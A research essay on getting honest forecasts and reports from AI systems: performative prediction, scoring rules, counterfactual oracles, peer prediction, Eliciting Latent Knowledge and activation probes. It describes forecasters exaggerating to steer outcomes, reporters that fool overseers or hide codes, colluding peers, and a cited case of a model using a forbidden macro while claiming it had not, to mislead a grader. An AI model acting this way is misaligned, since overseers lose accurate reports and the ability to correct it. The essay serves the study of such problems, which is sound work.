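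The simplest case is a straight line,

f(r) = p* + a(r − p*)

where p* is the fixed point and a is the strength of her influence. If a is 0.2, raising the forecast by ten points raises the probability by two. For the Brier payment, G' is 2r − 1 and G'' is 2, so the derivative is 2(1 − a)(p* − r) + a(2r − 1). Setting this to zero gives

r = p* + a(p* − 0.5)/(1 − 2a)

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. The formula holds for a below 0.5. With stronger influence, she does best to claim certainty in whichever outcome p* makes more likely. The table compares the two famous rules.

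| Fixed point p* | Influence a | Best Brier report | Resulting probability | Best log report | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.631 | 0.606 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.888 | 0.826 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.824 | 0.712 |

In the third row, the forecaster rewarded under the Brier rule reports that the event is certain, although it has a 14 percent chance of not happening. The log score prevents this because its penalty is infinite when an event reported as certain doesn't happen.

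The money at stake can be very small. In the first row, she expects 76 cents from the fixed point and less than a tenth of a cent more from her best report. Her expected payment changes little near its maximum, so she loses almost nothing by being honest, whereas usually this flatness means that a forecaster loses little by being dishonest. A person with even a slight dislike of misleading readers would therefore probably announce 0.6. In the third row, exaggerating earns her two cents. An AI system that training has pushed towards the highest possible score may have no such dislike, so even a tiny gain could be enough to make it exaggerate.

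If a forecast tends to defeat itself, a is negative and the error goes in the opposite direction. Suppose p* is 0.8 and a is −0.2, perhaps because confident predictions of victory keep a candidate's supporters at home. The report with the best expected Brier score is then 0.757, which makes the resulting probability 0.809. The forecaster still makes the likely outcome more likely, but by understating her confidence.

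### How wrong the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in these examples arises for almost any f. A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report on a yes/no question only if the forecast has no marginal influence there (f' is zero) or the forecaster has no stake in the outcome there (G' is zero, as at 0.5 under the Brier and log scores). For a smooth f drawn at random from any reasonably spread-out distribution, the probability that either condition holds at such a fixed point is zero.

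If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the probability by more than L points, the error is at most L times the largest value of |G'/G''|. That value is 0.5 for the Brier score and about 0.22 for the log score. A forecaster paid by the Brier score is therefore off by at most ten points when L is 0.2, and by at most one point when L is 0.02. In the paper's simulations with a linear relationship between forecast and probability, the worst errors reached this limit for every L up to 0.5.

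For yes/no questions, the client can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a rule whose curve G has a small slope relative to its curvature everywhere. An exponential curve works. If G'(r) = e^(Kr), then G'/G'' is 1/K at every report r, and the error is at most L/K. With L = 0.5, setting K = 50 keeps the error to at most one percentage point.

But the penalty for the same small misreport is then e^(50/6), or about 4,000, times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another, and that an AI model trained on such a rule might predict badly where the stakes are low. They prove that the client can't avoid this by choosing a different curve, because any rule that achieves such a guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error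 shrinks.

The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a strong preference between fixed points. Its curve rises from left to right, so the newspaper's system would score highest near the highest fixed point and announce a chance close to 0.9. The mirror-image rule, with G'(r) = −e^(−Kr), would lead it to announce a chance close to 0.1. A client with a preferred outcome could use this to her advantage, but under either rule the forecaster is choosing what happens to the bank.

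With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given strength of influence. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks at best in proportion to the influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear functions to see how large errors might be with five outcomes, and calculated the best report for each under the quadratic rule, equivalent to the Brier score. The calculation finished for 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, and half lay between 0.042 and 0.138. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared errors, so 0.1 corresponds to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The reports were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point.

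These figures are a poor guide to how wrong real forecasters are. In the simulation, the forecast completely determines the outcome probabilities, and each function assigns a random distribution to every outcome the forecaster might declare certain. Most public forecasts have much less influence. Someone who knew how strongly readers reacted to a particular forecast would learn more from the bound than from these figures.

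### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed removing the forecast's influence on the scored outcome instead of changing the scoring rule. Their "counterfactual oracle" submits an answer, and a random draw determines whether anyone will see it. Most of the time, people read the answer, but only after the oracle's episode has ended with a reward of zero. Occasionally, the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome, and automatically rewards the oracle with a proper score.

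The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't affect the outcome. It therefore does best by reporting the probability the event would have if nobody saw the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a causal diagram, in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

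Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. When people saw it, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network learned to predict the fixed amounts almost perfectly. But if it predicted 6 and people saw the prediction, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8. An accurate public prediction would have been 10.5. More training did not close the gap, because the network never received a score for the predictions that people saw.

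The forum post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such an oracle, describes this as a drawback accepted in exchange for safety, since the answer may concern a world that its readers don't live in. That is a serious defect for a newspaper reader with money in the bank, but it may be what someone asking about dangers wants, because the unread forecast describes what will happen if she does nothing in response to it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks hope its predictions will prove false, because they intend to prevent the harm.

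The method also limits which questions the client can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, and the event must happen even when nobody has read the forecast. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the client must be willing to test the treatment after hiding the oracle's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the client hides one answer in a hundred, it must ask a hundred questions for each one the oracle learns from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that plans in a model where nobody reads its answers. The client then doesn't have to hide real answers, but must trust the model.

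Using several oracles can also undo the protection. If the client hides one oracle's answer and then asks a second the same question, the first will predict a world in which people read the second's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that much depends on which imaginary world the oracle considers and how it represents that world internally. According to the post, the versions developers have some idea how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

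### Audits

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) keeps the forecast public and adds a fine for misreporting. In the version that corresponds to the straight line above, an event would have probability p* without the forecast, and the forecast moves the probability part of the way from p* to the forecast value. An auditor may then detect that the expert misreported, and is more likely to detect larger misreports.

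Suppose the chance of failing equals the square of the distance between r and p*, and the fine is c dollars. With the one-dollar Brier payment, Chan's formula for the best report becomes

r = p* + a(2p* − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4a)

With no fine, this formula reduces to the earlier one. A fine of $1.40 cuts the exaggeration in the first row of the table from 3.3 points to 1, and lowers the report in the third row from 1 to 0.85. But Chan proves that no finite fine removes the exaggeration completely, for any strictly proper rule and any p* between 0 and 1 except 0.5. The expected fine grows with the square of the misreport, so, like the scoring penalty, it is too small to deter a very slight exaggeration.

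Chan proposes paying the expert a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy. The expert then has no stake in the outcome, and only the audit affects her choice, so she reports p*. This resembles an ordinary salary with a penalty for fraud, and it may work where an auditor can read the expert's notes. It doesn't help a client who can't find out what the expert believed, because the chance of failing the audit depends on p*. Chan also admits that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

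The remedy also uses a different standard of honesty, because Chan counts a report as honest if it equals the probability before the forecast, even if the forecast then changes that probability. In the straight-line model, such a report also matches the probability after the forecast. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 0.5. If an event starts with a 0.8 chance and the expert reports 0.8, the chance falls to 0.69. The expert passes the audit even though the forecast her readers receive is 11 points too high.

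### A separate forecast for each response

The policymakers in the Covid-19 example made every forecast wrong. The forecaster could solve this problem with two forecasts, saying that a surge is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Both stay true whatever the policymakers do. Climate scientists do the same when they publish temperature projections for several levels of emissions.

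Boeken and colleagues work out when this is possible. A correct forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditioned on, and no hidden common cause links that response to the outcome. If the forecaster knows only a diagram of causes, and the diagram allows either condition to fail, a correct forecast may not exist. Conditioning on the response suits a government choosing between two policies better than a bank whose thousands of depositors decide separately. The newspaper could forecast the chance of a run for each possible level of withdrawals, but predicting the withdrawals is most of the problem.

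Even if correct forecasts exist, the client must give the forecaster a reason to report them. As with the two products in the previous section, the forecaster can gain by steering people towards the response whose result is easiest to predict. Her forecast for the chosen product was true in that example, but Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee even that if the client knows nothing about how forecasts lead to responses.

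For example, suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.5 without extra police and 0.1 with them. The city sends police only if the forecast chance of a jam with police is at least 0.15, because it believes they would otherwise have nothing to do. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 and 0.1, no police come and she expects a Brier payment of 75 cents. If she raises the second number to 0.15, the police come, the chance of a jam falls to 0.1, and she expects almost 91 cents. She therefore earns more by giving a false forecast for the response the city chose. The city's rule is foolish, but a scoring rule must handle such rules too if it is to work for every possible reaction.

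Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first applies when the client always takes the action that looks best according to the forecasts. She can then give the forecaster a share of the proceeds, as in the previous section. To reward a full and accurate forecast as well, they add a small strictly proper score, which is safe if the client knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some minimum. If her utility runs from zero to one dollar and the gap is always more than ten cents, she can add a Brier payment of up to ten cents. A forecaster who leads her to a worse action then loses more than ten cents and gains at most ten from the Brier payment. The client has to be sure of the minimum before she sees any forecasts, so the method best suits stark choices, such as whether to attempt a risky operation.

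The second solution removes the reward for predictability. A Brier penalty has two parts: the squared error of the forecast and the unpredictability of the event itself, which is q(1 − q) for an event with probability q. A forecaster with influence gains by reducing the second part. The client can charge her only for the first part if she observes several outcomes that occur under the same forecast. For a forecast r and n outcomes in which the event happened a fraction m of the time, the penalty is

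(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (q − r)², so every accurate forecast has an expected penalty of zero, whether the event is a coin toss or nearly certain. A single estimate can be negative, which makes it a bonus. For example, if a forecaster says 0.6 and the event happens in seven cases out of ten, the penalty is about −0.013. This doesn't change the incentives of a forecaster who cares only about the average penalty.

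This works for traffic or loan defaults, where one forecast covers many similar cases, and the client doesn't need to know how people react. It requires at least two outcomes for each response that occurs, so it can't score a forecast about a single bank run. It also makes the forecaster indifferent between fixed points. If the newspaper's system covered many identical banks, the payments would not favor a forecast of 0.1 over one of 0.9.

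### Training that takes the outcome as given

A developer can also obtain accurate performative forecasts by changing how the forecaster learns. The simplest method, which is also the usual response to changing data, is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and fit a new forecast to the results. On the straight line with p* = 0.6 and a = 0.2, a developer who starts at 0.5 observes a frequency of 0.58 and publishes that. The next frequencies are 0.596 and 0.599, and the forecasts approach 0.6. They don't go on to 0.633, because each new forecast is fitted to the latest outcomes as if a different forecast would not have changed them.

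Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the model doesn't affect the data too strongly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if a forecast of r produces a probability of 1 − r, a developer who starts at 0.7 and keeps retraining will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. The conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues propose avoid this problem because the probabilities being learned don't change when the forecasts do.

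Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, connect this to the way developers train neural networks. In gradient training, the model makes a forecast, the outcome arrives, and the training procedure adjusts the model in the direction that would have improved its score on that outcome. The average adjustment to the report is proportional to

G''(r)(f(r) − r)

which is the first term of the derivative given earlier. The second term, the reward for influence, is missing because the procedure treats the outcome as a fixed number. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. The adjustments average zero only at a fixed point, so if training settles on a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, that forecast is accurate.

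The main objection is that the fixed point reached depends on chance. Retraining lowers the forecast to 0.1 if the newspaper first publishes 0.55, but raises it to 0.9 if the newspaper first publishes 0.65, in which case the bank probably fails. Treutlein and Hudson accept this but prefer it to the alternative, because the system isn't selecting the outcome for a purpose of its own. They also note that a developer could restrict such a system to questions with a single, safe fixed point. Doing so requires knowing a good deal about f. Depositors are also worse off with an accurate forecast of 0.9 than they would have been with an accurate forecast of 0.1.

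Prediction markets can work in a similar way. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, the published forecast is an average of the traders' reports, weighted by their capital, and each trader receives a proper score for her own report. A trader with 1 percent of the capital has 1 percent of the influence. If a one-point change in the published forecast moves the probability by half a point, her Brier-maximizing report will be within a quarter of a point of the probability that results. When every trader is small, the published forecast is close to a fixed point. One large trader can move it away from the fixed point by exaggerating. The small traders will still predict the resulting probability accurately, so their reports will be a better guide than the published forecast, which includes her exaggeration.

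### Would a trained forecaster use its influence?

Treutlein and Hudson's argument suggests ordinary gradient training is fairly safe in this respect, especially when the model learns from historical data. Its predictions can't change the past, so trying to influence outcomes would give it no advantage in training.

They stress that other methods do reward a model for influencing the outcome. In a policy-gradient method, the developer has the model try different reports and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On the bank-run question, announcing 1 would earn 94.6 cents on average and announcing 0.1 would earn 91, so the model would learn to announce 1. The same happens if the model learns to estimate the score of each possible report and picks the one with the highest estimate. A developer can also reintroduce the incentive by accident if she runs gradient training with many different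 settings and keeps the version with the best total score, since that version may be one that makes outcomes easier to predict.

According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the ideal forecaster for safety would ignore every effect and implication of its own predictions. The paper calls such a forecaster unlikely to arise without special effort, and identifies no training process that would make one more likely. A model may instead recognize that its prediction is evidence about the world, and choose a prediction that indicates it will score well. On historical data, this model could score exactly as well as one that ignores its influence, so training on that data would not favour either.

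The two positions are more compatible than they appear. The argument about gradients concerns which behaviour training rewards, and Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a model may pursue a different objective on new questions. The two sides disagree about what a capable model will do the first time it realizes that people will read its forecast and that any of several forecasts would come true if published. Neither side has tested this experimentally. Hudson's small networks did learn to manipulate a simulated client, but their training rewarded influence.

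A developer could test a model trained only on historical data by giving it questions with a known f, like the one about the bank. If the model took the outcome as given, it would settle on 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it started. A model that used its influence to improve its Brier score would report 1 from any starting point.

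## Questions that no observed outcome will settle

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, but for some questions nobody ever observes the outcome. No later event will show whether a restaurant deserved its review, or whether a thief swapped a diamond for a perfect copy. The client can instead score the forecaster against a judge's verdict, but a strictly proper rule then rewards the forecaster for predicting that verdict.

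Let p be the forecaster's probability that the true answer is yes, and q her probability that the judge will say yes. The client pays according to the verdict, so the expected score of a report r is

G(r) + G'(r)(q − r)

This is highest at r = q and does not depend on p. Suppose she thinks a diamond in a vault is safe with probability 0.3, but expects a judge who sees only the camera footage to call it safe with probability 0.95. Under the one-dollar Brier payment, she expects 95 cents from reporting 0.95 and 53 cents from reporting 0.3. Honest reporting costs her 0.65² dollars, or about 42 cents, and that cost rises in proportion to the stake.

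The client could try to work back from q to p, using the price formula for contracts with disputed resolutions, q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. Here m is the chance that the judge calls a safe diamond stolen, and f the chance that she calls a stolen one safe. If m is zero, f must be 13/14 to give the numbers above. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(1 − m − f)

The denominator is 1/14, so dividing by it multiplies any error in q by 14. A forecaster who misreports q by one percentage point loses a hundredth of a cent and moves the client's estimate by 14 points. A client who thinks f is 0.9 will calculate that the diamond is safe with probability 0.5. She is also unlikely to know f, because a thief who knows what the judge can see will plan the theft accordingly.

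### Scoring answers against other answers

A client who can ask several people can score their answers against one another. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed this in 2005 and called it peer prediction. Suppose Alice and Bob each inspect a diamond that is as likely to be real as fake. Each reaches the right conclusion 80 percent of the time, independently of the other. If Alice concludes that the diamond is real, she thinks Bob will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

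The client knows these numbers too. When Alice says "real", the client enters a forecast on her behalf that Bob will say "real" with probability 0.68. When she says "fake", the client enters 0.32. The client pays Alice the one-dollar Brier payment for that forecast, with Bob's answer as the outcome, and pays Bob in the same way based on Alice's answer. If Bob is honest, Alice expects 78 cents from an honest answer. If she lies, the client enters a forecast 36 percentage points away from her belief, which lowers her expected pay by 0.36² dollars, to 65 cents. Neither inspector can expect to gain by lying while the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

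There is another equilibrium, in which both always say "real". If Bob says "real" whatever he sees, Alice does best to say "real" too. Both then earn 90 cents without looking at the diamond, more than they earn by being honest.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes some of this temptation, and the client doesn't need to know how accurate the inspectors are. Each member of a large crowd gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric average of its predicted shares, so it scores well if it is more common than people expected. If the diamond is real, 80 percent of honest inspectors answer "real", but the average prediction is only 58.5 percent, because those who saw a fake expected most others to say "fake". "Real" then earns 0.31 and "fake" earns −0.62. If the diamond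 is fake, the two scores are swapped. Someone who saw a real diamond expects 0.13 from saying so and −0.43 from lying. A separate log score rewards accurate predictions. If everyone says "real" and predicts that everyone will, the answer earns the logarithm of 1, which is zero.

Another approach pays Alice for the information her answer gives about Bob's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies such payments, which must be zero on average when the answers are unrelated and must never rise when someone scrambles her own answers. The paper shows that any proper scoring rule supplies such a payment. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who knows only that Bob says "real" half the time expects 75 cents for forecasting his answer. After hearing Alice's honest answer, the forecaster expects 78.24 cents, so Alice's answer is worth 3.24 cents. The table compares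 the two ways of paying an inspector.

| What the inspectors do | Average pay for predicting the other | Average pay for information |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 78 cents | 3.24 cents |
| Alice always says "real", Bob is honest | 72 cents | 0 |
| Alice says the opposite of what she saw, Bob is honest | 65 cents | 3.24 cents |
| Both say the opposite of what they saw | 78 cents | 3.24 cents |
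| Both always say "real" | 90 cents | 0 |

If a client pays inspectors for the information in their answers, agreement that carries no information earns nothing. But an inspector who swaps "real" and "fake" earns as much as an honest one, because the swapped answers carry the same information. The client therefore has to assume that inspectors use the two words in their ordinary sense.

### How many questions a client needs

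The client usually doesn't know how the two inspectors' answers are related, so she has to estimate this from the answers. Aznag and colleagues ask how many questions she needs for a payment that is right on average. They prove that with three or fewer, the only such payment is zero. With four or five yes/no questions, exactly one scheme works, apart from changes of scale. The computer scientist Yuqing Kong had already discovered it and called it determinant mutual information. With six or more questions, other schemes also work.

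To run Kong's scheme with four diamonds, the client splits them into two pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the inspectors agreed that one diamond was real and the other fake. It counts as −1 if each inspector called one real and one fake but they disagreed about which was which. Any other pair counts as 0. The client multiplies the two numbers and pays the product in dollars. Inspectors who always say "real" get nothing. Honest inspectors win a dollar 5.6 percent of the time, lose a dollar 2.4 percent of the time, and otherwise get nothing, for an average of 3.24 cents.

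So honest inspectors must accept some risk that those who don't look can avoid. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that honesty doesn't dominate constant answers in several information-based schemes whose payments can be negative, so a sufficiently cautious inspector would rather say "real" every time. It adds that one well-known scheme, which plugs the observed frequencies straight into an information formula, guarantees honesty only with unlimited questions, because the estimate is biased. Aznag and colleagues reduce the luck in Kong's scheme by making the payment independent of the order of the questions. They also describe a payment based on the quadratic score that needs fewer than three questions on average, though it sometimes needs more.

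All these results assume that the questions are alike and that each inspector treats them the same way. A reviewer who has rated fifty restaurants roughly meets these assumptions, but an expert asked about one diamond does not.

### Language models as peers

A shortage of data matters less with language models, because they can answer thousands of questions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a separate model, the expert, to predict another model's answer. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability the expert assigns to the other model's answer after seeing the first answer, minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned before. The expert earns a log score for each prediction. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, it is an equilibrium for all the models to answer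 honestly, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. Qiu and colleagues prove that an approximate version holds when beliefs differ, provided the pools of models and experts are large and come from the same population.

In their training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost in the first and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge. In a separate test, model judges did worse than random guessing at recognizing deceptive models 5 to 20 times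 their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

This is good evidence that a weak expert can punish a lone liar. But only one of the four models supplying answers had instructions to deceive, so a liar always faced an honest majority. The models also chose among answers that already existed, so they had no chance to discover a shared code during training. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion for further research, and the diamond example shows why it matters. If the expert keeps believing that Alice and Bob are honest while both always say "real", each earns ln 0.68 − ln 0.5, or 0.31, compared with an average of 0.066 for honesty. The theorem rules this out as an equilibrium because the expert would do better by noticing that the answers had changed, but a fixed expert like the one in the experiment won't notice.

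Even without collusion, peer prediction can also reward models for reproducing a human examiner's mistakes. If every model gives the answer that a typical examiner would accept, the answers will predict one another very well, even when they are wrong.

### The vault and its reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI system that has more information about the answer than any judge. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would like best.

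Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predictor must somehow represent the theft and the picture to forecast the footage correctly, but the people choosing between sequences see only a diamond on its pedestal.

The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using any of the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and reward it for matching their answers. Two very different reporters do equally well. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage.

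The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer on every case that people judge correctly, so they receive the same training score on those cases under any scoring rule. If people sometimes label a theft as safe, the human simulator scores higher, just as the forecaster at the start of this section earned 95 cents instead of 53. After training, the system may find a theft that fools everyone, and only the direct translator will report it.

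Better labels are the obvious remedy, but only a partial one. The researchers could have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits one. A reporter that imitates an observer who thinks of only three others will miss the attack and lose points. A reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, will get full marks, but it will still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

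The operator could therefore use AI assistants to learn that physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. They want a method that adds only a little to the computing power used in training, since developers may not use one that multiplies it. Within that limit, the reporter could imitate the best-informed person that the available computing power can produce, and it would still fail on anything that this person didn't understand.

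### Prizes and counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary. If two futures produce the same footage but the diamond is safe in only one, a human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator distinguishes them. The counterexample is a reporter that uses an irrelevant part of the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider consistent with the footage, then describes that situation. If the diamond is safe in thirty of a hundred futures with identical footage, an honest reporter answers "yes" thirty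 times and "no" seventy times. A reporter that uses the seed can give each answer fifty times, which is more varied, but its answers are unrelated to where the diamond is.

A more promising idea was to train an auxiliary model to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and to reward the reporter when the reconstruction was good. Random answers would be little use for this. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. Entrants proposed removing stylistic differences and requiring the answers to be consistent. In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter tells a coherent story that fits the footage, but chooses the unobservable details, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, to convey as much as possible about the predictor's state. ARC regarded this as a substantially more pessimistic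 assumption and gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the answers be required to change gradually. Suppose a thief commits a series of thefts, each time raising a picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. By the tenth attempt the picture goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames. The direct translator reports ten thefts. The human simulator reports nine and then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe, although the event has barely changed. But it is hard to measure how much the predictor's internal state has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" could reverse what it represents about the world while barely changing its state, and the direct translator's answers would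 then jump.

Other entrants wanted to train on the judgments of increasingly careful overseers and extrapolate to a perfect one. ARC answered that the model might learn to imitate an overseer who is somewhat better than any in the training data but can still be fooled. Labelling each judgment with the overseer's level of care makes this harder, but the model still has to extrapolate to a level that never occurred in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a version of this idea, training a language model on varying levels of oversight so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. ARC's counterexample applies directly to this method, and only tests on questions that fooled all the training evaluators could show whether the extrapolation works.

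ARC also rejected a proposal to train many reporters and keep those that agree, because if training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with one another. The same objection applies to peer prediction.

### How strict should the test be?

These counterexamples come from a method in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation where it fails. The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because a single conceivable failure is enough to reject the strategy.

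In most of the test cases, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by probabilities, and people use a simpler one. Real neural networks are much messier. Christiano and colleagues answer the objection that their cases are unrealistic by arguing that some parts of a real network probably do work this way, and that a method that fails on a simple predictor is unlikely to work on a complicated one. They also worry that a method tested only on today's models could stop working soon after AI systems surpass people, when there might be little time to find another.

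A known counterexample is a good reason not to rely on a method, but it doesn't show that the method would fail in ordinary training. Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating, and that training therefore favors it. For a question like "Is the diamond in the room?", translation might well be easier, because the predictor already represents the diamond, while the reporter would need to build a model of human error from scratch. ARC expects that in practice one of the proposed methods would produce direct translation in some places and something closer to human imitation in others. A developer who needs to choose a method this year has to find out by experiment which places those are, and could reasonably use a method with a known counterexample as long as she doesn't treat it as a guarantee.

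### Reading internal activity

Most experiments since then study the activations of existing language models, which are the long lists of numbers that a model's layers calculate for each piece of text. To detect a particular property, researchers fit a probe, a simple formula that is often just a weighted sum of activations.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes encouraging early results. Collin Burns and colleagues used unlabeled data to find directions in a model's activations that corresponded to truth, and Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose recovered correct answers from "quirky" models whose outputs were wrong. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports that probes stayed reliably above chance even when a multiple-choice format lowered the model's accuracy. So a model's activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give.

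That is weaker than showing that the model believes the answer. *MechELK* (2026) offers a formal definition, under which a model has latent knowledge of a fact if some weighted sum of its activations is higher for the correct answer than for every other answer. Read literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. For a yes/no question, whenever the two answers produce different activations, some weighted sum ranks "yes" higher and another ranks "no" higher, so the model would "know" both the fact and its opposite. The definition becomes informative only if one set of weights has to work for many questions, including ones the researchers didn't use to choose it. Even then, a set of weights that tracks what educated people accept will pass on any question that educated people get right.

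*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system very close to the prize proposal about answers that another AI can use. One model describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The versions evaluated at Anthropic reproduced 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, up from 30 to 40 percent before this training.

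The team looked for the hidden codes that ARC had worried about. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow during training. That is good evidence against a code in the wording. It is little evidence against ARC's harder counterexample, in which the code is in the content, because a false detail survives translation. The descriptions contain many false details. For example, one might name a particular Korean king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Deleting false claims related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. A false claim can therefore help the reconstruction, and nothing in the training penalizes it for being false.

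Some of the findings are nonetheless hard to dismiss. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one when the formula was included. It never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had evidently captured something the model was using.

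In a related case from a training run, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. The line was described in readings of the model's activations as a way to mislead a grader, although the model never wrote that this was its purpose. Its internal activity seems to have reflected a difference between what it had done and what a grader would accept. But anyone could read the script and find the macro, so the researchers could check the description against the facts.

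No such check exists for other beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They call the model's true belief "unobservable", so they varied the evidence instead. Their method's descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. In 50 transcripts of real coding work, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. This is about as much as anyone can do without access to the belief itself. It shows that the measurement responds to the right things, but a description that inferred the likely belief from the text would respond to them too.

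An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles on models that had learned to use a secret word without revealing it. Further training on those models' activations could make an oracle miss particular concepts instead of making it better at reading those models. An overseer who received no warning from such an oracle might conclude that there was nothing to find.

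### Truth, or what a judge would accept

Developers are already using these tools, mostly to catch misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. It also describes probes that detect this in real time. When a model reward hacks, the verdict on its work is wrong, so an overseer needs this kind of signal. The signal's reliability is easiest to establish for cheating that people can also recognize in some other way.

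In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months at most. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

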